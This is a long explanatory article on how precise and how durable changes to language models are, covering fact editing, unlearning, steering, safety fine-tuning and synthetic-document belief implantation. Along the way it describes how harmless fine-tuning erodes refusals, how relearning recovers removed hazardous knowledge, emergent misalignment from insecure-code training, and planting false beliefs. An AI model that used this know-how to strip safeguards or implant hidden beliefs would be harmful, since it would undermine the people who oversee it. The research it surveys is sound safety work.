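# The trade-off between precision and durability when editing model behavior

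## What it means for a change to a model to be precise or durable

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It uses those predictions to do everything else, from answering a geography question to refusing to help with a crime. Building a model is expensive, so people who want different behavior usually alter one that is already trained. They correct an outdated fact, remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, or train the model to refuse certain requests. An *intervention* is any deliberate change to a trained model's behavior, whether made in its weights, in its activations or through its training data.

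An intervention that works can also be judged by its precision and durability. Precision is how little it affects besides its target, and durability is how much of its effect remains after someone trains the model further, argues with it or rewords a question. There are reasons both to believe and to doubt that improving one makes the other worse. The terms need to be defined first, because people use "precise" to mean at least three different things.

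### Weights, activations and training

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in large matrices within *layers*, which process a text one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each position separately. *Activations* are the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes a text, and they change with every input while the weights stay fixed. The activations at any point form a long vector, so researchers speak of *directions* among them, such as the one that separates activations that lead to a refusal from those that lead to a compliant answer.

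Training sets a model's weights by *gradient descent*. A program calculates how the model's error on some examples would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this on more examples. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains far fewer numbers by freezing the original weights and learning an addition to them. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, writes the new matrix as W₀ + BA, where W₀ is the original matrix. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than either d or k. The number r is the *rank* of the update, meaning the number of independent directions in which it can act. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together hold about 65,000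 numbers, against nearly 17 million in the original. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) applied rank-8 LoRA to the attention matrices of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion weights in 16 layers, and trained 0.16% as many numbers as the model contains.

### Four families of intervention

*Knowledge editing* replaces a fact stored in a model by computing a small update to its weights. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a common example, in which an editor wants the model to complete "The president of the United States is" with Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. Since January 2025, the correct edit has been the reverse. ROME, a well-known editing method, finds one MLP layer that seems to hold the fact and adds a rank-one update to a matrix in that layer.

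*Unlearning* is training or editing a model to remove specified knowledge or capabilities, such as the ability to recite someone's home address. It requires a *forget set*, the data whose influence should be removed, and a *retain set*, the data on which the model's behavior should stay the same.

*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. To make an assistant flatter users less, an engineer can average its activations over flattering answers and over frank ones, subtract the flattering average from the frank one, and add the result to the activations during each new answer. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the engineer stops adding the vector. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) similarly distinguishes manipulating activations at run time from making a localized weight update, whose result lasts.

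*Safety fine-tuning* teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help poisoning a neighbor's dog. Developers train the model on examples of good responses and then on human preferences between responses. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model already represents harmful content from its original training, and that safety training adds a route from those representations to a refusal. The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model carries out, which papers call the attack success rate.

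### Three meanings of precision

The *footprint* of an intervention is the number of weights, layers or directions it changes. An edit can be small by one of these measures and large by another, so the phrase "a small edit" is of little use unless the writer specifies the measure. LoRA, for example, trains few parameters, but the product of its two trained matrices, BA, generally changes every entry of the matrix it is added to, so its footprint is small in directions and large in weights.

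*Scope* is the range of inputs on which behavior changes. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes it in the standard way, with an edit request, which pairs an input with the desired new output, and a locality set, which represents all the other behavior that should not change. It recommends testing scope with prompts that share most of their words with the edited prompt but ask for something else, because an edit is most likely to affect those by mistake. Unwanted change outside the target is called *collateral damage*.

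*Selectivity* is how far an intervention acts on computations that only the target behavior uses. It is the hardest of the three to see from outside. A single element of a network can take part in encoding many things at once, which researchers call superposition, and *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives this as the reason why simply deleting elements is too coarse a way to remove knowledge. The arithmetic of training points the same way. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, write the update that a text produces in an MLP matrix as

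ΔW = Σₜ gₜ ⊗ aₜ

where aₜ is the activation entering the matrix at token t (a word or part of one) and gₜ is the gradient at its output. The activation carries whatever the model represents at that point: the hazardous detail, but also the fact that the text is in English and concerns viruses. An update built from it will disturb other English texts about viruses too. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and colleagues took the 50 directions along which activations varied most on a biohazard forget set, and found that these also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on harmless text from the same domain. The strongest directions corresponded to words such as "virus" and "the". Content peculiar to the forget set sat in the weak ones.

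These three properties do not always occur together in practice. Yang and colleagues used ROME to give GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the single new fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The footprint was small, a rank-one update to one layer, but afterward the model could no longer write coherent text and scored close to random guessing on three standard tasks. Most edits did not cause such a collapse, and those that did came from certain cases in one of the two datasets tested. But the usual check on scope could miss a collapse. After an edit to GPT-2-XL that reassigned an Apple product to Microsoft, the model had a perfect locality score because the test covered too few other things. Yet it scored 55% on a two-choice test where guessing earns 50%, and its perplexity was above 6,000. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.)

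Subramanian and colleagues changed far fewer weights than a rank-one update does. They set to zero a few weights in OLMo-1B that earlier work had identified as critical, and perplexity rose 3,663-fold. Four other models collapsed in the same way, but there was no measurable effect in five more, where the team chose the weights by size alone. Their training experiments are clearer evidence that the choice of weights matters, because they hold the number of weights fixed. OLMo-1B originally scored about 61% on a four-choice science test. Training only its 4,096 largest weights lowered the score to 26%, about chance, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64%.

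A change to every weight can also stay narrow. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes and then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model give malicious answers on many topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. After rank-32 LoRA, 3.41% of the answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Within LoRA, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. One explanation Drake and Eberstadt offer is that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the coding habit in isolation, so training strengthens a general "bad character" direction that the model already has and that also produces insecure code.

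This pattern is not a general rule. Smaller Qwen models showed no such peak at low rank, and full fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-weight model on openly harmful medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. But the experiment does show that we cannot infer how broadly a change affects a model's behavior from how much of the model it modifies.

A method's precision also depends on how it is implemented. Researchers had long dismissed ordinary fine-tuning for changing single facts. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute its poor record to training on each fact until the model learned it before moving to the next. They made fine-tuning a leading editing method by training in normal batches and choosing a better layer to update.

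The strength of an intervention complicates all of these comparisons. Most interventions can be made stronger or weaker, and *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) notes that a stronger edit changes the behavior more but also disturbs the model more. The paper therefore compares methods under a common limit on damage, since otherwise one method could score higher just because it was applied more strongly. With perplexity allowed to rise by at most 15%, Llama-3.1-8B avoided sexist answers when instructed to give them 82.5% of the time with the paper's weight edit and 12.5% of the time with steering.

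### What a change has to survive

Durability is always durability against something, and the literature uses at least four disturbances that have little in common.

The most ordinary threat to durability is *benign fine-tuning*, further training on harmless data unrelated to the change. For example, a hospital might adapt a model to its own paperwork without considering the model's refusals. This training can weaken factual edits, knowledge removal and refusals. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of edits with an "edit flip ratio", the share of previously working edits that no longer work after fine-tuning.

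In a *relearning test*, a tester tries to recover knowledge that a model has unlearned by briefly training it on related material. This training may instead teach the knowledge afresh, so Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, divide the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. They unlearn both parts, retrain on one and test on the other. If answers from the part left out of retraining come back, the model must have kept them in some form.

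Arguing with a model or asking it to scrutinize its own beliefs can test the durability of a change without altering the weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims in models and then had a second model argue against each claim for four turns of conversation. In another test, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that claims supplied through the prompt yield to push-back more than claims trained in through documents, even when the model has been trained to accept claims from the prompt.

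Rephrasing the prompt is the mildest way to disturb an edit. Editing benchmarks routinely test the original wording, paraphrases of it, and neighboring facts that the edit should not have changed. An edit that fails on a paraphrase has a problem of scope as much as durability, because it covers fewer inputs than intended.

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked the model to criticize a text that asserted it. Results also depend on the amount of retraining, so a claim that a change "survives relearning" is incomplete without that amount. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared several unlearning methods that started from roughly equal scores on a test of hazardous knowledge.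 With enough retraining, the knowledge came back under all of them. The paper's own, more localized method delayed the recovery but did not prevent it.

Steering doesn't fit this scheme well because the steering vector isn't stored in the weights, so later training can't erase it. It makes more sense to test whether the same vector still has the same effect on the retrained model.

### The conjecture and its rival

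The conjecture is that narrow changes are more fragile than diffuse ones, where a *diffuse intervention* is one that changes many weights through varied training data. If a behavior depends on one small adjustment, any later training that alters that adjustment will undo the behavior, whereas a change learned from thousands of different documents does not depend on any single adjustment.

Two findings lend some support to a trade-off between precision and durability. Slocum and colleagues found that surgical edits to a fact failed under pressure, while training on tens of thousands of varied synthetic documents often produced a claim that held. Guo and colleagues found that refusal depends on a low-rank pathway near the model's output, which as few as 100 harmless training examples can disrupt. Neither finding isolates the cause. Document training differs from a surgical edit in the amount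 and variety of text as well as in footprint, and Slocum and colleagues used LoRA for it, so the weight changes were low-rank even though the data was diffuse. The pathway that Guo and colleagues describe is narrow in another sense, since ordinary safety training produced it without any attempt at a small edit.

Durability matters in practice because models rarely stay as their makers left them. Cheng and colleagues note that deployed models typically go through several stages of adaptation, often with different techniques. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing open models (those whose weights anyone can download), hosts more than two million public models, and its users increasingly publish their own fine-tuned versions and adapters. In a later report, quoted by Constellation Research, the company counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, with roughly 180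 to 210 new ones a day during the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba's own count is above 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Not all of these involve new training. Some only repackage a model so that it runs on a laptop, and Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, exclude such copies when they count derivatives. Still, anyone who corrects a fact or removes a capability in a popular open model should expect other people to retrain it.

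If the conjecture holds, that person must choose between a precise change that has to be redone after every adaptation and a durable one that disturbs much of the model's other behavior. Durability can also be undesirable. Cheng and colleagues point out that a malicious edit that survives fine-tuning would pass unnoticed into every model built on the edited one.

The rival idea is that a more precise change, in the sense of a more selective one, should also be more durable. Sondej and colleagues argue that most unlearning methods write their changes into directions that the forget set shares with ordinary text, and that later training on similar material moves these directions first. In their account, this is why the changes both do collateral damage and are easy to reverse. Xiao and colleagues independently reach a similar diagnosis, finding that relearning reverses changes along dominant,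 widely shared directions much more readily than changes along minor ones.

The two ideas contradict each other only if "narrow" means the same thing in both, and mostly it does not. The method that Sondej and colleagues propose filters its updates separately in each MLP module it edits, so it can edit many layers and still avoid the directions the model uses for harmless text. Such an intervention is broad in the layers it covers but precise in the directions it changes, and if it lasts, supporters of either idea can cite it as evidence. Comparisons are informative when they vary one property and hold the others fixed, as with two unlearning methods that do equal damage to general ability but write to different directions.

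## Changing a fact by editing a few weights

A single fact is the smallest thing people commonly try to change in a language model, and the methods for changing one make some of the smallest edits to the model's weights. The best-known methods, including ROME, first find where the model seems to store the fact and then update the weights there, an approach called *locate-then-edit*. Its developers have worked hard to protect everything outside the target, so it is a good place to check whether precision makes edits less durable.

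### How locate-then-edit works

The approach treats an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. In its simplest form, an MLP has one matrix that produces a long vector of activations and another, W, that converts this vector into the layer's output. The vector entering W is the key, k, and the output is the value, v, so v = Wk. Suppose the input is "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by". At the last token of the product's name, the key identifies the product and the value carries information about it, including its link to Microsoft. Attention in later layers moves that information to the end of the phrase, where the model predicts the next token.

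Kevin Meng and colleagues based ROME on this view in 2022. To locate a fact, they corrupted the input for the subject so that the model could no longer give the answer. They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring MLP activations at the subject's last token had a strong effect in the early and middle layers.

The edit itself has three steps. ROME obtains a key k\* for the subject by averaging the vector that enters W when the subject follows several different opening texts. With all weights fixed, it then adjusts the layer's output by gradient descent until the model answers "Apple", with a penalty for changing what the model takes the subject to be. The result is the new value v\*. Finally, it updates W so that k\* produces v\*:

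W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The column vector (v\* − Wk\*) is the required change in output, and the row vector (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines which keys trigger it. C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text, so it records how heavily such text uses each direction. Its inverse makes the edit respond weakly to common directions and strongly to rare ones. For any other key k, the edit acts at a strength of

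s(k) = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

which equals 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for everything else.

ROME handled one fact at a time. In 2023 the same group published MEMIT, which inserts thousands together and spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. It works out what the output of the last of these layers should be for each fact, then has each layer supply a share of the remaining gap. The update to one layer is

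Δ = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the keys of the new facts, the columns of R are the changes that this layer should contribute, and λ sets how much weight existing knowledge gets. MEMIT therefore compromises between old and new facts, whereas ROME forces the new one to hold exactly.

AlphaEdit, published in 2025, protects existing knowledge more strictly. If the columns of K₀ are the keys of facts to preserve, AlphaEdit computes a projection P for which PK₀ = 0 and applies ΔP instead of Δ. The outputs for the preserved facts then don't change, because (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. The directions that P retains form the *null space* of the preserved knowledge. Real keys have at least a small component in almost every direction, so in practice AlphaEdit keeps the directions in which their components are smallest.

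A separate line of work trains a second network to do the editing. MEND (2022) takes the gradient that fine-tuning on the new fact would produce and converts it into a more targeted update. MALMEN later scaled this approach to many facts. Today people use ROME and MEMIT mainly as baselines for newer editors.

### An illustration: how a precise edit could fade

The formula for s(k) suggests one way narrow scope could make an edit fragile. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from a real model.

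Suppose keys have only two directions, and ordinary text uses the first heavily and the second rarely, so that C = diag(1, 0.01). The fact to change has the key k\* = (1, 0.2), which gives C⁻¹k\* = (1, 20) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 1 + 4 = 5. Another subject, whose facts should stay the same, has the key (1, 0). The ROME edit changes the output for that key by 1/5, or 20%, as much as it changes the output for k\*. An edit that omits C would change it by 1/1.04, or 96%, as much. ROME affects the other subject less because it relies on the rare direction, the only one in which the two keys differ.

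Later fine-tuning might alter the layers below the edit so that the same words produce the key (1, 0.1). The edited matrix would be the same, but the ROME edit would act at (1 + 2)/5, or 60%, of its original strength, while the blunt edit would keep 98%. An idealized AlphaEdit update, which responds only to the rare direction, would leave the bystander unchanged and keep 50% of its strength.

| Edit | Effect on the bystander (1, 0) | Effect left if the key drifts to (1, 0.1) | Effect left if the key drifts to (0.9, 0.2) |
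|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, without C | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| ROME | 20% | 60% | 98% |
| Null-space projection | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The last column shows that precise edits don't always fade faster. Drift of the same size along the common direction reverses the ranking, because the precise edits barely depend on that direction. Drift can also strengthen an edit. If the key moved to (1, 0.3), the ROME edit would overshoot to 140%. Whether precise edits fade faster in real models depends on where fine-tuning moves the keys, which has to be measured.

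### What happens to edits when someone fine-tunes the model

The broadest test is *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covered 232 configurations. Its final version, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, covered 254. The team used MEMIT or AlphaEdit to put 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into a model, then trained it on 170,000 commonsense reasoning questions. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of each weight change separately. They had also planned to fine-tune a distilled DeepSeek model, but neither editor worked well enough on it. With 10,000 facts from one dataset, MEMIT's success rate was below 4% whichever layers they edited.

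The facts came from two datasets that define a successful edit differently. COUNTERFACT consists of false statements, such as the claim that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, and an edit succeeds if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. zsRE consists of real facts in question form, and the model has to produce the answer itself. Both datasets include paraphrases and neighboring facts. A model can pass these tests by giving the new answer without believing it.

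The table below gives the COUNTERFACT results for 1,000 edits, in percent.

| Model | Editor | Edits working before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning | Neighboring facts correct before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 81.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.4 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 80.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 93.4 | 78.4 | 92.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 72.4 |
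| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 100.0 | 94.0 | 47.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 99.1 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 84.0 |

GPT-J kept nearly all of its edits on this dataset, while Llama 2 lost about half of its edits in every case except MEMIT followed by LoRA. But on the stricter zsRE test, LoRA lowered GPT-J's success rate after 10,000 MEMIT edits from 97% to 67%, and full fine-tuning lowered it to 89%.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA, because the success rate on zsRE fell by a relative average of 38% with full fine-tuning and 29% with LoRA. But the average for full fine-tuning combines a 4.5% decline for GPT-J with a 74% decline for Llama 2, and both results have a simpler explanation than the type of fine-tuning.

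Full fine-tuning also damaged Llama 2's recall of similar facts that had not been edited. An unedited copy preferred the false COUNTERFACT answers 11% of the time before full fine-tuning and 45% afterward, while its score on neighboring facts fell from 91% to 50%. Each item compares two answers, so the scores after fine-tuning are close to chance. Full fine-tuning also taught Llama 2 the new tasks poorly, with an average score of 55% against 80% for LoRA. GPT-J averaged only 37% on the new tasks after full fine-tuning and 64% after LoRA, so its edits may have survived full fine-tuning because the model learned less. A fair comparison would have to train the models until they had learned the same amount.

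COUNTERFACT gives a cleaner comparison of MEMIT with AlphaEdit than zsRE does, because both editors scored about 87% on it after editing 10,000 facts. After LoRA, MEMIT scored 70% and AlphaEdit 38%. On zsRE, MEMIT's score for 10,000 edits to Llama 2 was 48.6% both before and after LoRA. But the unedited model already answered 45.6% of those questions correctly, so the edits had added little that LoRA could remove.

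AlphaEdit was also more precise on Llama 2. With 1,000 edits, it left 84% of neighboring facts correct, against 70.5% for MEMIT, though it carried over to fewer paraphrases (68% against 94.5%). This is the trade-off the conjecture predicts, and the two methods were compared on the same model, with the same facts and later training. On the other two models, AlphaEdit disturbed neighboring facts slightly more than MEMIT did, and with 1,000 edits it lost no more to LoRA than MEMIT. The COUNTERFACT results don't support Cheng and colleagues' description of AlphaEdit's greater decay as consistent across all three models. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit decayed more than MEMIT under LoRA only at 10,000 edits, falling from 93% to 54% while MEMIT fell from 79% to 62%.

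A success rate can understate how many edits fine-tuning removes, because some edits that initially failed start to work afterward. The Edit Flip Ratio should help here because it counts only the losses. (Its written definition divides this count by the number of successful edits, while the formula divides it by all edits. The difference is small when nearly every edit succeeds.) Cheng and colleagues report the ratio only for GPT-J. With 10,000 zsRE facts and LoRA fine-tuning, 15.6% of MEMIT's edits and 25.3% of AlphaEdit's flipped.

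Other entries in the preprint cannot be right as reported. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits followed by DoRA, it reports a 66-point fall in success on zsRE but a flip ratio of zero. For 10,000 MEMIT edits on COUNTERFACT followed by LoRA, 94% of the edits still worked, so at most 6% could have flipped, but the reported flip ratio is 22%.

Several success rates also look like copying errors. With 100 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE, GPT-J and Llama 2 have exactly the same scores before and after DoRA training on all three measures. The 21.9% for AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL in the table above is doubtful because the preprint gives identical scores for 1,000 and 10,000 facts. Its summary of average declines also swaps the LoRA and DoRA columns, although the two methods gave similar results. The Llama 2 comparison on COUNTERFACT has none of these problems and shows the same pattern at all three numbers of edits,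 so it is the study's most reliable evidence that AlphaEdit's edits can be less durable.

Editing also made later training less effective. In 122 of 144 cases, an edited model did worse on the new tasks after fine-tuning than an unedited model with the same training. Testing the model immediately after the edit would not reveal this side effect.

### Edited facts and facts from pretraining

Fine-tuning can make a model forget anything, so the loss of edited facts is more informative if facts from the model's original training survive. Wen and Zhang (2025) compared the two in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They chose 50 facts to edit and 100 to leave alone, all of which the model knew with a clear margin over its second-best answer. They edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, MEMIT, MALMEN or ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, and made sure that every edit worked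 at first. Then they trained the model on web text, other COUNTERFACT facts, movie-review classification or instruction following. To avoid teaching the model about the chosen facts, they removed training texts that shared keywords with them.

Edited facts generally faded much more. Retention of the original facts was around 80% after editing and stayed there through all four kinds of training. The results for Llama 3 8B after instruction training were similar:

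| Editor | Edited facts retained | Original facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Every original fact passed the test before editing. The drop to 80% happened during editing, and later training added almost nothing to it. That is a large loss for an edit to one unrelated fact, and Wen and Zhang also found similar retention in models they fine-tuned without editing. The gap between edited and original facts under ROME is too wide for this oddity to explain. However, MALMEN's tie is less impressive than it looks, because its edited facts fell from 100% during fine-tuning while the original facts barely changed.

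An edited fact fades with further training even though the model initially gives it a higher probability than the original fact had. In GPT-2 XL, ROME gave new answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the original facts. In the Windows Mobile example, the probability of "Apple" was 99.2% after the edit, but fell to 29.7% after less than half a pass through the web text and to 4.9% after 1.2 passes. The most probable answer became Intel, not the original Microsoft. Cheng and colleagues also saw a third answer replace the edited one in some of their examples. After an edit moved the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, fine-tuning moved it to London. They also noticed that the edits that survived often had common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", though this comes from reading a small number of cases.

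The kind of later training also mattered. ROME's edits did worst after web text, classification and instruction training, and best after training on other COUNTERFACT facts. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to the dataset's short prompt format, which training on more of the dataset preserves. They suggest that original facts last because the model was trained on them in many different wordings and probably stores them across many layers, while an edit depends on one layer or one wording. However, MEMIT changed six layers and retained less than ROME, which changed one, so using more layers was not enough by itself. MEMIT was also inserting ten facts at a time, so the number of layers was not the only difference between them.

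### Overwriting, drift and the layers above

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* attributes AlphaEdit's greater decay to its null-space projection. On the simplest reading, the edit sits in directions that existing knowledge does not need, so nothing prevents later training from overwriting it. The null space plays a different role in the drift explanation from the illustration, where the edit weakens because changes in earlier layers alter the key, even if the edited matrix stays the same.

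The way gradient updates work casts doubt on the explanation that fine-tuning overwrites the edit. A gradient step changes a weight matrix only along the directions of its input activations. AlphaEdit writes in directions that ordinary text hardly activates, so full fine-tuning on ordinary text should have little direct effect on the edit. LoRA is less constrained because one of its two small matrices starts with random values and can carry an update into unused directions.

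Freezing layers provides a more direct test. If training removes edits by overwriting them, the edits should survive when the edited layers are frozen. Cheng and colleagues tested this on GPT-J after using MEMIT to insert 100 zsRE facts into six layers. Before training, 99.1% of the edits worked. This fell to 89.9% after DoRA training of all layers and to 86.4% after training only the unedited layers, so freezing the edited layers did not protect the facts. The two models learned the new tasks about equally well, averaging 67% and 66%. Training only the edited layers left 95.8% of the edits working, but that model averaged just 41% on the new tasks, so it may have kept its edits because it learned so little.

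For Llama 2 edited with AlphaEdit, Cheng and colleagues report a much larger effect. Of 100 edits, 98% worked after training every layer and 72% after training only the non-edited layers. This comparison is unreliable because the 98%, along with the scores given for the unedited model, matches the preprint's results for GPT-2 XL to the second decimal. Elsewhere, the preprint reports 61% for Llama 2 after training every layer. If the 72% is correct for Llama 2, freezing the edited layers helped preserve the edits. The GPT-J result is therefore the better guide, although it comes from one set of 100 facts and the difference between 89.9% and 86.4% is small.

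The GPT-J experiment trained layers both below and above the edits, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Wen and Zhang's experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, comes closer to separating their effects. They edited layer 1 with ROME or single-layer fine-tuning, then trained only the layers beyond a threshold of 10, 20, 30 or 40. This froze the edited layer and everything below it, so training could neither shift the key nor overwrite the edit. Edited facts still faded more than original ones unless training was limited to the layers after 40. Training must therefore have changed how the layers above the edit used its output.

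This also fits the odd behavior of the faded facts. If the edit had only weakened at its own layer, the output there would lie somewhere between the old value and the new one, and we might expect the model to answer Microsoft or Apple. A third company is easier to explain if later layers have started to process that output differently. MALMEN's good retention is consistent with this too. Its edits were in the last six layers, with more than 40 trainable layers below them that could cause drift and few above that could change how the result is used. But MALMEN also calculates its edits differently, so their position may not be the reason they lasted.

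In another test, Wen and Zhang edited layer 10 and trained only a window of five layers. Retention was lowest when the window was centered on the edit and higher when it was farther away. The centered window contains the edited layer and its neighbors on both sides, so all three causes could contribute. Freezing helps if it covers enough of the model, but it slows training and leaves less room to learn. Freezing only the edited layers does not seem to be enough.

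It is still unclear why AlphaEdit lost more than MEMIT on Llama 2, because the threshold test did not include AlphaEdit. Changes in the layers above would affect both editors, but drift along rare directions should hurt AlphaEdit more. To test this, researchers could use each editor to put the same facts into the same layers, then freeze everything below those layers during fine-tuning. If drift explains AlphaEdit's extra loss, the gap between the editors should close.

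### Edits to image models

Edits to image generators also fade, but how much depends on what the edit changes. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited text-to-image models and then fine-tuned them, in most cases on 1,220 captioned images in the style of the manga *Naruto*. One editing method, UCE, adjusts attention matrices to reduce gender stereotypes or remove unsafe content.

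He and colleagues conclude that edits generally fail to persist, but their results on stereotypes are milder. They scored the gender balance of pictures of six professions from 0 (equal numbers of men and women) to 1 (all one gender). In Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE lowered the average from 0.77 to 0.55. After fine-tuning, the average ranged from 0.49 to 0.61, depending on the method, while unedited models with the same fine-tuning scored between 0.71 and 0.78, so most of the improvement survived. The measure of decay counted any change as a loss, so the largest degradation reported, for pictures of teachers after LoRA, was a move toward balance, from 0.53 to 0.24. Individual professions did sometimes get worse, as when the score for CEOs rose from 0.50 to 0.70 after full fine-tuning.

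Removing unsafe content with the same editor was less durable. Human raters judged images generated from 50 risky prompts. The original model produced 10 unsafe images and the edited one 2, but the number rose to 11 after LoRA, 8 after full fine-tuning and 5 after DoRA. Part of the increase may have come from the model's built-in filter, which blocked fewer images after fine-tuning, so raters saw some that it might otherwise have replaced with black ones. On a newer model, FLUX, the unsafe count fell from 11 to 3 after the edit and rose to 7 after fine-tuning. The samples are small, but the results suggest that knowing the editor and how much of the model it changes isn't enough to predict how well an edit will survive fine-tuning.

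### Ordinary fine-tuning as an editor

If specialized editors produce facts that fade, their precision has to justify their added complexity. Yang and colleagues' results with fine-tuning cast doubt on whether it does. Their method, LocFT-BF, trains one small part of a model on all the new facts in ordinary shuffled batches. In tests of 3,000 facts each, it had a higher success rate than six specialized editors on every combination of three models and three datasets. On Llama 3 8B with zsRE, it reached 99%, against 64.5% for AlphaEdit and 26% for MEMIT. The model's average on general tests was 57.3 before editing, 57.0 after LocFT-BF, 54.7 after AlphaEdit and 25.7 after MEMIT.

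The locating step also turned out to matter mainly for side effects. Yang and colleagues tried training 160 places in Llama 3 8B, five components in each of 32 layers, and nearly all of them could learn the facts. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP carried the new facts over to paraphrases better, while training a single MLP matrix did less harm to general ability. The best compromise was often a matrix in one of the later layers, well above the layers ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

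On COUNTERFACT with Qwen2.5-7B, LocFT-BF answered 12% of the altered prompts correctly, against 41% for MEMIT. Adding varied prompts to its training data improved its results. The comparison measures general ability, not effects on neighboring facts, so it doesn't show that LocFT-BF's edits are narrower than AlphaEdit's. A plain gradient step resembles the blunt edit in the illustration because it writes along the key itself without correcting for C.

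Yang and colleagues tested whether edits survive further edits. When they fine-tuned on 1,000 facts one after another, in five groups of 200, the last group worked 96% of the time and the first only 51%. Shuffling the facts during training brought every group to at least 97%. LocFT-BF continued to work with 100,000 facts, and on the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 it got 99.8% of them right while the general score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. This kind of durability comes from training on every fact many times and, when new facts arrive, adding them to the full set and training again.

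Yang and colleagues did not test whether edits survive when someone fine-tunes the edited model for another purpose. The closest evidence is from Wen and Zhang, who found that single-layer fine-tuning retained 63% of edited facts in Llama 3, while ROME retained 37%. They trained each fact separately and in an early layer, so the figure may not carry over to LocFT-BF. A developer who keeps a list of edits may not need them to last, because they can rerun LocFT-BF after each round of training, and it takes less than a second per fact on models with seven or eight billion weights. But someone who downloads an edited model and fine-tunes it can't reapply the edits without knowing which facts its makers changed.

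## Changing a fact by training on many documents

ROME and AlphaEdit start from a single sentence, such as one naming Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile. But a model learns most facts from many texts that state them in different words or assume them. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* imitates this process. A developer describes a world in which the new fact is true, has a language model write thousands of documents from that world, and trains the target model on them. Few interventions are more diffuse, so the conjecture predicts that facts taught this way should be more durable than edited ones.

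### How the training works

Slocum and colleagues built on a procedure that Rowan Wang and colleagues published earlier in 2025. One of their false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The first step is to write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true, including reasons for the claim and its consequences. In the cake example, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. This detail helps when the claim conflicts with other knowledge. For instance, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the model would need to know whether the length of the year changes.

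A language model then lists kinds of documents, such as textbook chapters and news articles, and generates ideas for specific documents of each kind. It writes each document and revises it once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 per fact.

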